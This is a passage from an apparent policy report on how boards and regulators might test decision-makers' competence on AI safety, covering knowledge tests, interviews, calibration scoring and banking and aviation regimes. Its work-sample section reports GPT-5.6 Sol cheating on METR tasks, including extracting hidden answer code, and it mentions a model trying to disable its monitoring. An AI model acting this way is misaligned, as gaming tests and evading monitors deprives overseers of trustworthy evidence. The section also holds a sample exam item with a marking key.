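Researchers should probably assess the group that makes the decision, together with the advisers it can actually use. At OpenAI, for example, this might be the board's safety committee and its advisers rather than the full board. Researchers could count an adviser if the committee chose them, can contact them without going through management, and hears from them before it decides. Ruth would meet these conditions, so researchers should also record who employs each adviser and what that employer stands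 to gain. Assessing individuals is still useful when one executive has the final say.

A group's average or highest level of knowledge can be a misleading guide to how well the group judges. Suppose a committee of five has one expert, who judges safety claims correctly 80% of the time, and the other four always follow the expert. The committee is then right 80% of the time. A second committee of five has no expert, but each member is right 70% of the time and they make their mistakes independently. Their majority vote is right 84% of the time. If each member were right only 65% of the time, that figure would fall to 76%, below the first committee's 80%. The second committee would also do worse if its members made the same mistakes, which is likely when they all read the same briefing.

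Giving all members a basic level of knowledge isn't always better than having one excellent expert. Basic knowledge matters more when the expert may have a conflict of interest, because the other four members of the first committee would follow biased advice just as faithfully. Debevoise recommends baseline AI literacy for every director. Several of the investors thought a board's minimum level of literacy might matter more than having a specialist, and wanted MSCI to measure it alongside individual expertise. A shared minimum might also help directors understand each other. Shapira and Nili cite research in which boards with more varied skills did not perform better, possibly because their members had too little in common.

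Most skills matrices can't show whether a board meets such a minimum, because they record only whether each director has a skill. The energy company DTE grades its directors on four levels, from limited knowledge to technical expertise. If a company graded AI knowledge this way, readers could see the board's lowest score as well as its highest, although the company would still be grading its own directors. For an AI safety committee, a reasonable minimum might be the ability to recognize without help that a drop from three incidents to none is weak evidence that retraining worked.

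## How can expertise be tested directly?

A board or a ministry can ask its own people to answer questions, interpret a report or predict a result, and mark their responses. This avoids most of the problems with judging expertise from biographies, but it works only if senior people agree to be tested. Few directors or officials have taken such a test, and the existing examples mostly cover law or basic statistics.

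### Knowledge tests

In a knowledge test, everyone answers the same questions, and the score is the number they get right. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) reviews the tests available for AI. AICOS has 51 questions on subjects such as how AI works and how to recognise it, and a shorter version, AICOS-S, has 12. GLAT has 20 multiple-choice questions on generative AI. But in most AI-literacy questionnaires, people rate themselves on statements like "I feel confident about using AI", according to Stuff (2025).

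Companies often start a skills matrix by asking directors to assess themselves. In four studies, the same people rated themselves and took a test. Verí collected the results of three, and *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports the fourth.

| Test | People | Correlation between self-rating and score |
|---|---|---|
| An older test designed for university students | 120 German-speaking adults | 0.21 |
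| AICOS | 514 German-speaking adults | 0.04 |
| AICOS-S | 2,131 German-speaking adults | 0.05 |
| Zhang and colleagues' test | 288 teachers in Taiwan | 0.07 to 0.24, depending on the topics compared |

Verí pooled the first three studies and got a correlation of 0.055, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.16. At that level, if two people took the test, the one with the higher self-rating would get the higher score about 52% of the time. The estimate is uncertain because all three studies come from one research group and the largest reports a correlation and a p-value that are inconsistent with each other. Measurement error can't explain much of why the correlation is so low. If the test and the self-rating each had a reliability of only 0.7, correcting for measurement error would raise a correlation of 0.05 to about 0.07.

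Self-ratings and test scores might also differ because they cover different things. Zhang and colleagues based both measures on the same four areas of AI literacy, and the correlations were still low. They classed 43 of the 288 teachers as overestimating themselves and 59 as underestimating. When they split the sample into groups, only the group with some previous AI training overestimated itself, and only mildly. A short course may therefore raise a director's confidence more than their knowledge, but this is only a possibility because the study didn't assign the training at random.

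Test scores are somewhat related to practical ability. In a study of 83 people, GLAT scores predicted performance on tasks with generative AI better than self-ratings did. But these tests are too easy, or too general, for people who make safety decisions. Half of the German-speaking adults got at least 8 of the 12 AICOS-S questions right, and a score of 11 marks roughly the top 15%. Most senior staff at an AI company would probably score 11 or 12, so the test couldn't measure differences between them. Verí found no validated test of whether someone can supervise AI agents, for example by limiting their permissions or checking that they did what they reported. *An Analysis of AI Literacy Scales* (Wu, Gießmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 scales for use with civil servants and found that they largely neglect applied skills and governance.

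Questions about evidence may be more useful than questions about AI. Between November 2021 and January 2022, a polling company put three statistics questions to 101 British MPs for the Royal Statistical Society. Masters reports in *Behind the numbers* that 52% knew the chance of getting two heads from two coin tosses. One in four members of the public got it right, according to the Royal Statistical Society's *Heads or tails* (2022). The hardest question described a virus test that wrongly gives a positive result to one in 1,000 uninfected people, and asked how likely someone with a positive result is to have the virus. Only 16% of the MPs correctly answered that there isn't enough information to say, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing among the five answers.

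The same question comes up when software monitors AI agents. Suppose a monitor catches every harmful action but also flags one in every 1,000 harmless ones, and that one action in 100,000 is harmful. About 99% of the flags are then false alarms. An official who takes a flag as near-proof of misbehaviour would be badly wrong, and a test could reveal this in two minutes. But three questions can't measure a person's statistical ability precisely, so a short test is better at finding serious gaps than at ranking people.

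### India's test for independent directors

Since December 2019, India has required independent company directors to join an official databank and, unless exempt, to pass an online test. Vig (2024), in *Proficiency of independent directors*, found no equivalent in any other country's company law. According to the Independent Director's Databank, the test covers company law, securities law, basic accountancy and corporate governance. It does not test knowledge of AI.

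The Bombay Chamber's *Registration of the Databank of Independent Directors* (2020), a letter from a business group to the government, complained that the test questions were about which forms to file and what fees to pay. It argued that they would put off industry specialists and would not show whether a director could exercise independent judgement. This criticism of the content seems fair, and a test of AI vocabulary would have the same fault.

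According to a press report enclosed with the letter, around 170 independent directors of listed companies had resigned in two months. In the report, Shriram Subramanian, who runs a governance research firm, said failing the test would be "a huge loss of face". But the chairman of one company gave other possible reasons for the resignations, including age and new rules on directors' responsibilities, so it is unclear how many directors left because of the test.

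The government softened the rules within about a year. The ICAI's *Further relaxations by the Ministry of Corporate Affairs till December 1, 2021* (2020), a notice from India's accountancy institute, records that the pass mark fell from 60% to 50% and that the service as a director or senior manager needed for an exemption fell from ten years to three. Directors can take the test at home or at the office under remote supervision, as the Indian Institute of Corporate Affairs' *Online Proficiency Self-Assessment Test* explains, and there is no limit on attempts. If attempts are independent, someone with a 20% chance of passing each time has an 89% chance of passing within ten attempts.

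By 17 July 2026, 44,681 people had registered and 30,001 had passed, according to the Independent Director's Databank. Many people will evidently take a test to get or keep a board seat. The figures are much weaker evidence about the most senior directors, because they are exempt. Moneylife, an Indian financial magazine, pointed out that the exemption would also cover all the independent directors of IL&FS, an infrastructure lender that had collapsed.

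A board that expects people to refuse a test could test candidates before appointing them, when they have a reason to agree. It could also test a whole committee and publish only the group's results, as the survey of MPs did. That would protect individuals from embarrassment, but shareholders wouldn't learn which members had failed.

### Structured interviews

In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same questions, and the interviewers score the answers against written descriptions of poor, adequate and good ones. Structured interviews had the highest validity of the methods Sackett and colleagues compared, although the underlying studies weren't about executives.

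For a safety committee, one question might be: "On Monday you learn that the testers examined last week's version of a model, and the team has changed it since. The launch is on Thursday. What do you do?" The anchors could be:

| Score | Answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | Accepts the team's assurance, or cancels the launch, without asking what changed |
| 3 | Asks what changed and whether the earlier results still apply |
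| 5 | Also asks which tests the team could repeat by Thursday, and names a result that would stop the launch |

Interviewers could also ask about a real occasion when technical evidence changed the candidate's mind, and they can check the story with somebody who was there. They should write down their scores separately before they discuss the candidate, because otherwise the others will probably adopt the most senior interviewer's opinion.

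Without fixed questions, interviewers may favour people they get on with. In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026) of about 600 US directors, 81% said fitting the board's culture was very important in a new member, and 27% said the same of specialised expertise such as AI or cybersecurity. Fixed questions don't remove this preference, but they make it harder for interviewers to present it as a judgement about competence.

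The method may give fluent speakers more credit than they deserve, and a board with no technical members may need outside help to write the anchors. Candidates can also prepare, especially if a recruitment firm gives them the questions.

### A work sample from METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol

In a work-sample test, candidates do a realistic piece of the job. For a safety committee, that could mean reading an evaluation report and advising on a decision. METR's June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol is good material for this.

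METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks and estimated its 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated by exploiting bugs or using forbidden methods. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR scored these attempts:

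| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. But based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, it concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

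Candidates have 40 minutes and no outside help for this task. They get METR's summary, without its statement that none of the figures is robust, and this invented memo from a research manager at the developer: "GPT-5.6 Sol has a time horizon of 11.3 hours, similar to models already on the market. It can't automate our research, so we don't need new limits on how our staff use it." They must say whether the safety committee should approve the memo, and why.

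A strong answer might read:

> I wouldn't approve this yet. All three figures come from the same test runs, but they differ because METR counted the cheating as failure, left it out, or counted it as success. The memo uses the lowest figure and omits its range, which goes up to 40 hours. That figure, 11.3 hours, may be too low because we don't know whether the model could have done the tasks honestly when it cheated, or too high if METR missed some of the cheating. Leaving the cheating out removes several of the most informative long tasks, so it doesn't solve the problem. The figures also measure how long the tasks take people, not how long the model can work alone. METR does think the model is well short of automating research, but it relies on benchmark scores that we supplied and on the general trend. I'd check whether the model could have cheated on those benchmarks too, and rerun the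 long tasks with the known loopholes closed. Until we have the results, a person should approve any change the model makes to our training code.

A weak answer might read:

> METR's standard method gives 11.3 hours, and we should follow it. The other two figures include cheating, so they aren't relevant. The model can therefore work alone for about 11 hours, which is impressive but in line with our competitors. METR has independently confirmed that the model is below the Critical threshold. I support the proposal, subject to robust monitoring and regular review.

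The weak answer is wrong about the 71 hours, which METR calculated by leaving the cheating out. It also treats a time horizon as running time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) warns against this mistake. "Independently confirmed" is too strong, because OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report before METR published it. METR says it didn't change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

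Examiners could give marks as follows:

| Point | Marks | Strong answer | Weak answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The figures come from the same runs, scored differently | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 11.3 hours isn't an upper limit on the model's ability | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| A time horizon isn't running time | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| METR's conclusion rests on other evidence, some of it from OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| OpenAI could review the report | 1 | 0 | 0 |
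| Asks for evidence that could change the decision | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **10** | **9** | **0** |

The weak answer gets no marks even though the memo's main claim may well be right. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) put the model below the High threshold for self-improvement, which is one level lower than Critical. A candidate who supported the proposal could still get full marks if they understood the evidence and explained what would change their mind. A candidate who demanded an immediate shutdown because of the 270 hours would also get no marks.

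There is some evidence that realistic tasks are more informative than general tests. Verí describes a US Navy robotics training programme in which a scenario based on the job revealed more about applied AI literacy than generic tests did. Scores on such tasks depend on which task a candidate gets and who marks it, so one task is not enough (National Research Council, *Performance Assessment for the Workplace*, 1991). If scores on any two tasks correlated at 0.3, the total from six would have a reliability of about 0.72 by the Spearman-Brown formula. Six 40-minute tasks would take four hours, which is a lot to ask of a director but little compared with the time a board spends choosing one.

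### Calibration and the Brier score

Someone can understand a report and still be far too sure of their conclusions. To measure this, an examiner asks for probabilities and waits to see what happens. The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, which is the average of

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If Maya says there is an 80% chance that outside testers will break a model's safeguards within a day, she scores 0.04 if they do and 0.64 if they don't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

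Exaggerating her confidence would worsen Maya's expected score. If she believes the chance is 70%, she can expect to score 0.21 by saying so, 0.25 by saying 90% and 0.30 by claiming to be certain (lower is better).

Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful, so the Brier score also measures how well they separate events that happen from those that don't. Suppose five of ten events happen. Tom gives all ten a 50% chance, so he is perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts don't help anyone tell which events are more likely. Maya gives five events an 80% chance, and four of them happen. She gives the other five a 20% chance, and one of them happens. She is also perfectly calibrated, but her Brier score is 0.16, which is better than Tom's 0.25 because lower scores are better.

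People being compared should forecast the same events, because some events are much easier to predict than others. They also need to make many forecasts, because luck can distort an average taken over only a few. Over 20 forecasts like Maya's, luck alone would typically shift her average by about 0.05 in either direction, more than half of her lead over Tom.

### Cooke's method

Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed a method for combining experts' estimates that also measures how good each expert is at estimating. Researchers have used it for problems such as volcanic eruptions and melting ice sheets. The experts first answer about ten questions from their field. They don't know the answers, but the researchers do or soon will. For each question, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range they are 90% sure contains the true value. The researchers then calculate two scores.

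*Statistical accuracy* is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least as badly as the expert being tested. Suppose someone's 90% ranges contain only 4 of 10 true values. A calibrated person's ranges would each have a 90% chance of containing the true value, so they would do that badly only about 15 times in 100,000. Ten questions can't detect milder overconfidence, because even a calibrated person's ranges would contain 7 or fewer true values about 7% of the time. Cooke's own calculation also checks how many true values fall above and below the middle estimates.

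*Informativeness* is higher when an expert's ranges are narrow. Without this score, an expert could do well by giving uselessly wide ranges. The researchers multiply the two scores and give more weight to experts with a higher product. An expert with a very low score may get no weight.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, collected 49 studies with 516 experts. Only 133 passed a calibration test at the usual 5% level. If all of them had been well calibrated, roughly 490 would have passed. The experts had been chosen for their expertise, so the result is a strong reason to test experts' calibration directly.

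Most of the studies had at least one expert who passed, so it was useful to identify those experts. Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights from 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest. Weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in 42 of the 49 studies. Performance weighting did better because it produced narrower ranges, although equal weighting had slightly better statistical accuracy.

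This is good evidence that the method works, but not that any one expert's score is reliable. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 questions, eight experts received weight in at least one split of the questions, and seven of those eight went from none of the weight to all of it depending on the split. A board that used ten questions to choose its head of safety would be relying heavily on luck.

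AI developers have an unusually good supply of test questions, because they run evaluations constantly and most directors never see the details. For example, a director could estimate how many of 200 runs included an attempt by an earlier model to disable its monitoring, and staff could mark the answer immediately. It is uncertain whether people who estimate well also make good release decisions, which depend on many other things.

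### Consistency

Sometimes nobody knows the right answer. An examiner can still check whether a person treats similar cases alike and different cases differently. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau ratio, or CWS, combines the two:

CWS = discrimination between cases / inconsistency on repeated cases

Suppose three directors read four safety reports and rate the risk of each from 0 to 100. A few weeks later they rate the same reports again, with the names and layout changed so the directors don't recognise them.

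| | Priya | Daniel | Karen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report 1 | 20, 24 | 30, 50 | 80, 84 |
| Report 2 | 40, 36 | 60, 40 | 62, 58 |
| Report 3 | 62, 58 | 45, 65 | 40, 36 |
| Report 4 | 80, 84 | 70, 50 | 20, 24 |
| Discrimination | 1,367 | 146 | 1,367 |
| Inconsistency | 8 | 200 | 8 |
| CWS | 171 | 0.7 | 171 |

Priya's average ratings for the four reports are 22, 38, 60 and 82, and her overall average is 50.5. Her discrimination is the sum of the squared distances between each report's average and 50.5, multiplied by two because she rated each report twice, and divided by three, which is one less than the number of reports. Each of her eight ratings is 2 points from that report's average, so the squares of these distances add up to 32. Dividing by the four reports gives an inconsistency of 8.

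Daniel's ratio is below 1, and random ratings would often score as high. His rating of a report depends more on which day he gives it than on which report it is, so a committee shouldn't rely on his ratings.

Karen has the same ratio as Priya but ranks the reports in the opposite order, so at least one of them is badly wrong. Karen may believe that a long list of problems shows thorough testing, and therefore a safe model. CWS can't detect that this rule is bad, because she applies it consistently. A high ratio therefore shows only that someone has a stable way of judging, though a low one is still a good reason to doubt them.

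Experienced professionals have tended to get higher ratios than novices in fields such as auditing and medicine, although the researchers had to decide beforehand who the experts were. In practice, the test would need more than four reports, and directors may remember a striking case even if its name is changed.

### Reviewing past decisions

A decision review uses real decisions instead of exercises. Before the vote, each person writes down what they would do, what evidence they relied on, what would change their mind, and how likely they think certain events are. Someone stores the record where nobody can edit it, and reviewers later compare it with what happened.

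Reviewers should mark the reasoning behind a decision before they learn the outcome, because a bad result makes almost any decision look careless. If a committee approved a release after a well-supported estimate put the risk of a serious incident at 2%, and the incident happened, the decision might still have been reasonable. Reviewers can score the forecasts separately once they know what happened.

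For example, suppose an Anthropic executive had written in September 2026 that there was an 85% chance METR would find the company's progress to be less than 1.5 times its earlier pace. METR's main estimate in November was 1.9, which would give the forecast a Brier score of 0.72. METR's staff were surprised too, so the score wouldn't prove that the executive had poor judgement. But the executive's written reasons might show whether they had examined the company's data or assumed that little had changed.

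This also helps with decisions that never produce a clear result, such as OpenAI's choice to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Its managers could have predicted whether the next version would do better on the two safety evaluations where Astra did worse. If each person made ten such predictions for each of five decisions a year, a company would have 50 scores per person annually.

The main difficulty is getting directors to forecast honestly. Lawyers may advise them not to write down their doubts, because shareholders could use them in court. Directors who expect colleagues to read their forecasts may also stay close to the consensus. Showing the forecasts only to a reviewer would reduce the pressure to conform, but not the legal risk.

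### How boards assess themselves

Many boards already carry out assessments, usually with questionnaires or interviews in which directors give their opinions of the board. The results depend on whether directors are willing to criticise their colleagues. In PwC's 2026 survey, at least 49% of directors said their boards' assessment processes weren't candid enough. PwC seems to have based this figure on a question about what limits candour, so it may include directors who had only a minor complaint.

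In the same survey, however, 55% of directors thought that at least one member of their board should be replaced. Of those, 39% gave insufficient expertise as a reason, up from 21% a year earlier. The 39% amounts to about a fifth of all directors surveyed. Only 36% of those who wanted someone replaced said their boards considered skill gaps when planning who would join next.

In PwC and The Conference Board's *Board effectiveness* (2026), 90% of executives also saw room to improve how their boards assess themselves. Executives can judge whether directors ask good questions, but many attend too few board meetings to do this well. *C-Suite Weighs in on Board Effectiveness* (Morrison, 2026) reports that only 10% of the executives attended every board meeting and another 17% attended most.

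More candour in directors' assessments of each other would help only to a limited extent, because colleagues' opinions are also a proxy for expertise and were a poor guide to accuracy in Burgman and colleagues' workshops. A board could add one work sample a year to its assessment, have someone outside the board mark it, and check whether the results match directors' opinions of each other.

### Leaks, AI assistants and the test-setter's opinions

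Test questions leak, and candidates can already prepare for the METR exercise because the report is public and Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains the three ways of scoring in a few paragraphs. Questions about vocabulary are even easier to prepare for, as Verí points out. A developer could instead use a recent internal report that the candidates haven't seen. Other organisations could change the figures in a public report so that they support a different conclusion.

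Answers also go out of date. In early 2025 a test might have included a question on whether AI had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the correct answer changed that July. In the Stuff article, researchers who develop such tests ask whether any measure of AI literacy can stay stable while AI changes so fast. Questions about small samples, false alarms and conflicts of interest will last much longer than questions about what models can do.

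AI assistants are a more serious threat to take-home tests. A language model could probably write a good answer to the METR exercise in seconds. Examiners can supervise the test in person, or follow a written answer with ten minutes of questions about it. But banning AI makes the test less realistic, since 99% of the executives surveyed by PwC and The Conference Board thought boards should use AI for oversight. Another version of the exercise would give candidates an AI-written summary that wrongly describes the time horizon in METR's report as running time. Candidates would get marks for noticing the error and checking the original report.

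The hardest part is keeping the test-setter's own views on safety out of the marking. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less. Another specialist could reasonably reply that a model that cheats and hides it is more dangerous than one that doesn't. A marking scheme that gave credit for one of these opinions would partly measure whether candidates agreed with its author.

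One solution is to have two specialists write the scheme together, one who generally favours faster releases and one who favours more caution, and to keep only the points both accept. They would probably agree that the 71-hour figure excludes the cheating and that the memo left out an important range. They might never agree whether to approve the memo, so the scheme shouldn't give marks for that decision.

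## What competence do regulators require of decision-makers?

Few boards test their own members, but regulators in banking and aviation check some of the people in charge. The table compares three of these regimes.

| | Euro-area banks | UK banks | US airlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the check | Experience, reputation, conflicts of interest, available time, and the board as a group | Honesty, competence and financial soundness | Licences and recent experience |
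| Who checks | European Central Bank (ECB) and national authorities | The bank, then its regulators | The airline, supervised by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) |
| Evidence | Questionnaire, CV, sometimes an interview | Application, references, sometimes an interview | Licences and work history |
| Sanctions | Rejection, conditions, removal | Rejection, fines, bans | Penalties for the airline, including loss of its operating certificate |

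### The ECB's assessment of bank directors

The ECB directly supervises 112 banks. When one of them chooses a new director or chief executive, it sends the supervisor a questionnaire and the person's CV. The ECB's *Guide to fit and proper assessments* (2021) sets thresholds for experience:

| Post | Experience that the ECB normally accepts as sufficient |
|---|---|
| Chief executive | Ten recent years in banking or finance, much of it in senior management |
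| Other executive director | Five recent years in banking or finance, in senior management |
| Non-executive chair | Ten recent years of relevant work, much of it in senior management |
| Other non-executive director | Three recent years of relevant work, in high-level management |

For executives, experience counts as "recent" only if it is no more than two years old. This presumably means they must have left their last relevant job within the past two years.

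The regulator looks more closely at people who miss a threshold, and the bank can argue that they will take training or that they have a skill the board needs. The guide gives IT experience as an example of such a skill. A computer scientist who has never worked in banking could therefore become a non-executive director if they learned the basics of banking.

Years of experience hardly predicted performance in the hiring studies, so the experience thresholds look like a weak test, although they may still exclude people who know nothing about banks. The ECB also expects every director to have basic knowledge of subjects such as accounting and risk management. It presumes that anyone with practical banking experience has this knowledge, so for most candidates it is again using experience as a proxy.

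The ECB normally requires new chief executives and chairs of the main bank in each group to attend an interview, and it can interview other candidates if it has concerns. Interviewers explore, among other things, whether the candidate can interpret the bank's own financial information and pick out the key issues, which is close to a work sample. The guide lists interview topics but gives no scoring scale, so two panels could judge the same answer differently.

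The ECB also assesses whether the board as a whole understands the bank's activities and main risks. The guide calls for enough members with knowledge of each area "to enable effective discussions and challenges", so a board that defers to a single IT expert might not meet this standard. Banks can assess their board's collective knowledge themselves with a matrix, which has the same weakness as the skills matrices in US proxy statements. However, the ECB's supervisors deal with the board regularly and can compare the matrix with what they have seen.

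The ECB can reject a candidate or approve them with conditions. It can also remove board members at any time if they no longer meet the requirements, according to JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' articles. National law limits how consistently the ECB can use these powers. According to Allen & Overy's *ECB publishes new guide to suitability assessment of bank managers*, banks remain responsible for their own appointments, and in some countries a new director can start work before the ECB has decided.

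### How often does the ECB turn people down?

The ECB's annual report for 2025 records 1,672 assessments of candidates. The ECB had concerns in 41% of them, most commonly about time commitment, experience and conflicts of interest. It imposed 27 conditions and 122 obligations and made four recommendations.

The report gives the share of decisions with such a provision as 9.15%. But the provisions add up to 153, which is 9.15% of 1,672, so the ECB seems to have counted provisions instead of decisions. If some decisions had more than one provision, the true share is lower.

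The report doesn't count formal refusals separately. When the ECB signals that it will refuse someone, the bank tends to withdraw the application. The figures below for 2019 to 2021 combine the ECB's case numbers with withdrawals reported in Allen & Overy's *ECB publishes annual report on banking supervisory activities in 2021*.

| Year | Assessments | Withdrawn to avoid a refusal | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
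| 2019 | 2,967 | 12 | 0.4% |
| 2020 | 2,828 | 22 | 0.8% |
| 2021 | 2,627 | 52 | 2.0% |
| 2025 | 1,672 | 30 | 1.8% |

The last row isn't quite comparable with the others because a change in the law means Italian banks no longer have to submit most reappointments. Reappointed people were probably less likely to fail, so the share for 2021 would have been higher than 2% without them.

A failure rate of about 2% could mean that the assessment stops almost nobody, or that banks no longer propose weak candidates because they expect the ECB to object. Allen & Overy attribute the rise in withdrawals to a stricter approach by the ECB. This seems right, since candidates are unlikely to have become several times worse in two years, but a stricter approach doesn't necessarily result in better directors.

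The ECB could use its own files to test whether its doubts about directors' experience predict later problems. Each year it has concerns about roughly 680 people and approves nearly all of them. If those whose experience it doubted later had more trouble with supervisors than other directors at similar banks, its judgements would have some criterion validity. The people who assess the later problems shouldn't know about the original concerns, because they might otherwise look harder at those directors.

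### The UK's Senior Managers regime

In 2010 the UK's Financial Services Authority approved Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister with little banking experience, as chair of the Co-operative Bank. The regulator wanted experienced deputy chairs to make up for what he lacked, so it was effectively relying on the board's collective suitability. The deputies didn't prevent the bank's problems, and in 2013 it revealed a £1.5 billion hole in its capital. When MPs asked Flowers for the bank's total assets, he said £3 billion, but the correct figure was about £47 billion.

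Parliament replaced the system under which he had been approved. The new one, the Senior Managers regime, has applied to banks since March 2016. Before appointing a senior manager, a bank must satisfy itself that the person is honest, competent and financially sound. It then needs approval from the Financial Conduct Authority or the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA). The bank also submits a statement of responsibilities setting out what the person is accountable for. For less senior staff who could do significant harm, the bank itself must certify their fitness every year.

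If a bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can punish the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. They therefore judge some managers on what they did in the job, which is better evidence of competence than a CV.

In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. The PRA eventually held the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, responsible, fining him £81,620 in 2023. It concluded that he had not done enough to make sure the supplier was ready to run the system. Abarca was experienced in IT, but a check on his credentials couldn't have shown whether he would accept a supplier's assurances too easily.

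There is little good evidence that the regime has improved decisions. In the PRA's 2020 evaluation, most firms said the regime had improved people's behaviour, but the PRA supervises these firms, which may have influenced their answers. Banks also had to meet stricter capital rules over the same period, so a simple comparison of failures before and after 2016 would not isolate the regime's effect.

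### Required posts at US airlines

US rules require a large airline to have a director of safety, a director of operations, a chief pilot, a director of maintenance and a chief inspector, unless the FAA approves a different arrangement. The director of operations must hold an airline transport pilot certificate, the highest grade of pilot licence, and have at least three years of relevant managerial experience in the past six years. The FAA can make exceptions for people with comparable experience.

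The licence requirement is stronger than a requirement for a certain number of years in banking, because a person has to pass a knowledge test and a practical test to get an airline transport pilot certificate. The airline can therefore rely on someone else's assessment. Airline captains also have to prove their skills again at least once a year, but managers don't have to repeat such a test to keep their posts.

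The director of safety is an exception. The rules require this person to be qualified through training, experience and expertise, but they don't specify a licence or a number of years. Competence in safety management is probably harder to define than competence in flying, and a regulator setting conditions for the head of safety at an AI company would have the same problem.

A required post also doesn't help while it is vacant. Alaska Airlines Flight 261 crashed in January 2000, killing 88 people, after a poorly lubricated part of its tail wore out. Inspectors who examined the airline that spring found that it had no permanent director of maintenance. Filling the post might not have prevented the crash, but the FAA could have noticed the vacancy without any technical knowledge.

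### The cyber-expertise rule that the SEC dropped

In March 2022 the SEC proposed a much lighter requirement for cybersecurity. Companies would have had to disclose whether any director had expertise in the subject and, if so, name the director and describe the expertise, but they would not have had to appoint an expert. The SEC argued that investors might want this information when deciding which shares to buy and how to vote in board elections.

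Barnes & Thornburg's *SEC Declines to Require Identification of Cybersecurity Expertise on Board* explains that the SEC's proposal did not define cybersecurity expertise. The SEC listed factors to consider, such as work experience, degrees, certifications and "other background in cybersecurity". That list would have let companies label almost any technology executive an expert. The financial-expert rule did define expertise, and boards still identified hundreds of new experts within a year.

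Critics objected more broadly that cyber risk isn't different enough from other risks to need its own expert on the board. NACD, the directors' association, called the idea "regulatory overreach" and said that managers were the right people to ask about expertise, according to Inside Cybersecurity. The Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance, and Incident Disclosure* (2023) also records complaints that the proposed disclosures on risk management and governance would give attackers a roadmap. That worry is reasonable for details of a company's defences, but disclosing a director's degree would help an attacker very little.

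In July 2023, the SEC dropped the requirement that companies disclose their directors' cybersecurity expertise. Its main reason was that effective processes are "designed and administered largely at the management level" (IR Magazine, *SEC adopts cyber-security rules without director expertise element*). It also decided that investors could make sound decisions without the information (JD Supra, *SEC Adopts New Rule on Cybersecurity*). The final rules passed 3–2 along party lines (Cooley, *SEC Adopts Comprehensive Cybersecurity Disclosure Requirements*). They still require companies to disclose their managers' relevant expertise. Mintz's *SEC Adopts Final Cybersecurity Rules for Public Companies* (2023) considers this more useful than disclosing directors' expertise, because managers make the day-to-day decisions.

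The SEC's reasoning is fairly convincing for an ordinary company, whose directors don't decide how to configure its firewall, but less so for an AI developer whose board or safety committee can stop a launch. Those directors make the decision themselves, so they have to know enough to disagree with managers who want to go ahead.

The US Federal Trade Commission requires certain financial institutions to appoint a "qualified individual" to oversee information security and report regularly to the board. But the institution decides who is qualified, and the directors may not understand the reports.

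### What do AI rules require?

The EU's AI Act has several provisions on competence, but none is aimed at the people who decide whether to release a model. As adopted in 2024, Article 4 required companies that supply or use AI systems to ensure "to their best extent" that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed removing this duty and instead requiring governments and the Commission to encourage AI literacy. Neither version included an exam or any other outside check of what people know.

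The Act sets stricter requirements for the people who oversee high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Companies that use these systems must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". Authority matters because an overseer who spots a mistake but can't overrule the software is of little use. But the company chooses the overseers, who supervise the system's use in one workplace and have no say in the developer's decision to release it.

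The Act's scientific panel advises the authorities on general-purpose AI models and can alert them to serious risks. The Commission selects the panel's members for their up-to-date scientific or technical expertise, and they must be independent of AI developers. So the EU checks the panel members' expertise more carefully than that of AI developers' executives.

Regulators may question bank directors about AI before they question the directors of AI companies. In February 2026 the EU's banking authority (EBA) and securities authority (ESMA) consulted on draft guidelines for assessing bank directors. Simmons & Simmons' *ESMA and the EBA consult on draft suitability Guidelines under CRD6* describes stronger expectations about digital risks, including AI. The EBA (2026) also wants to standardise the documents that large banks submit about their candidates.

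US states have concentrated on audits, and two California bills dealt with the people who carry them out. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state before doing certain audits, and SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI systems. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that California enacted laws in October 2026 that create a validation process for AI auditors. How much this process reveals about auditors' competence depends on what the state examines. A register would make it easier to complain about a bad auditor, but assessing competence would require someone to review auditors' work.

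Illinois's SB 315 requires safety audits. An audit examines a company's safety work, and a company could pass even if its directors didn't understand the auditor's report.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump described it as "morally binding". The one-page document commits each company to four measures:

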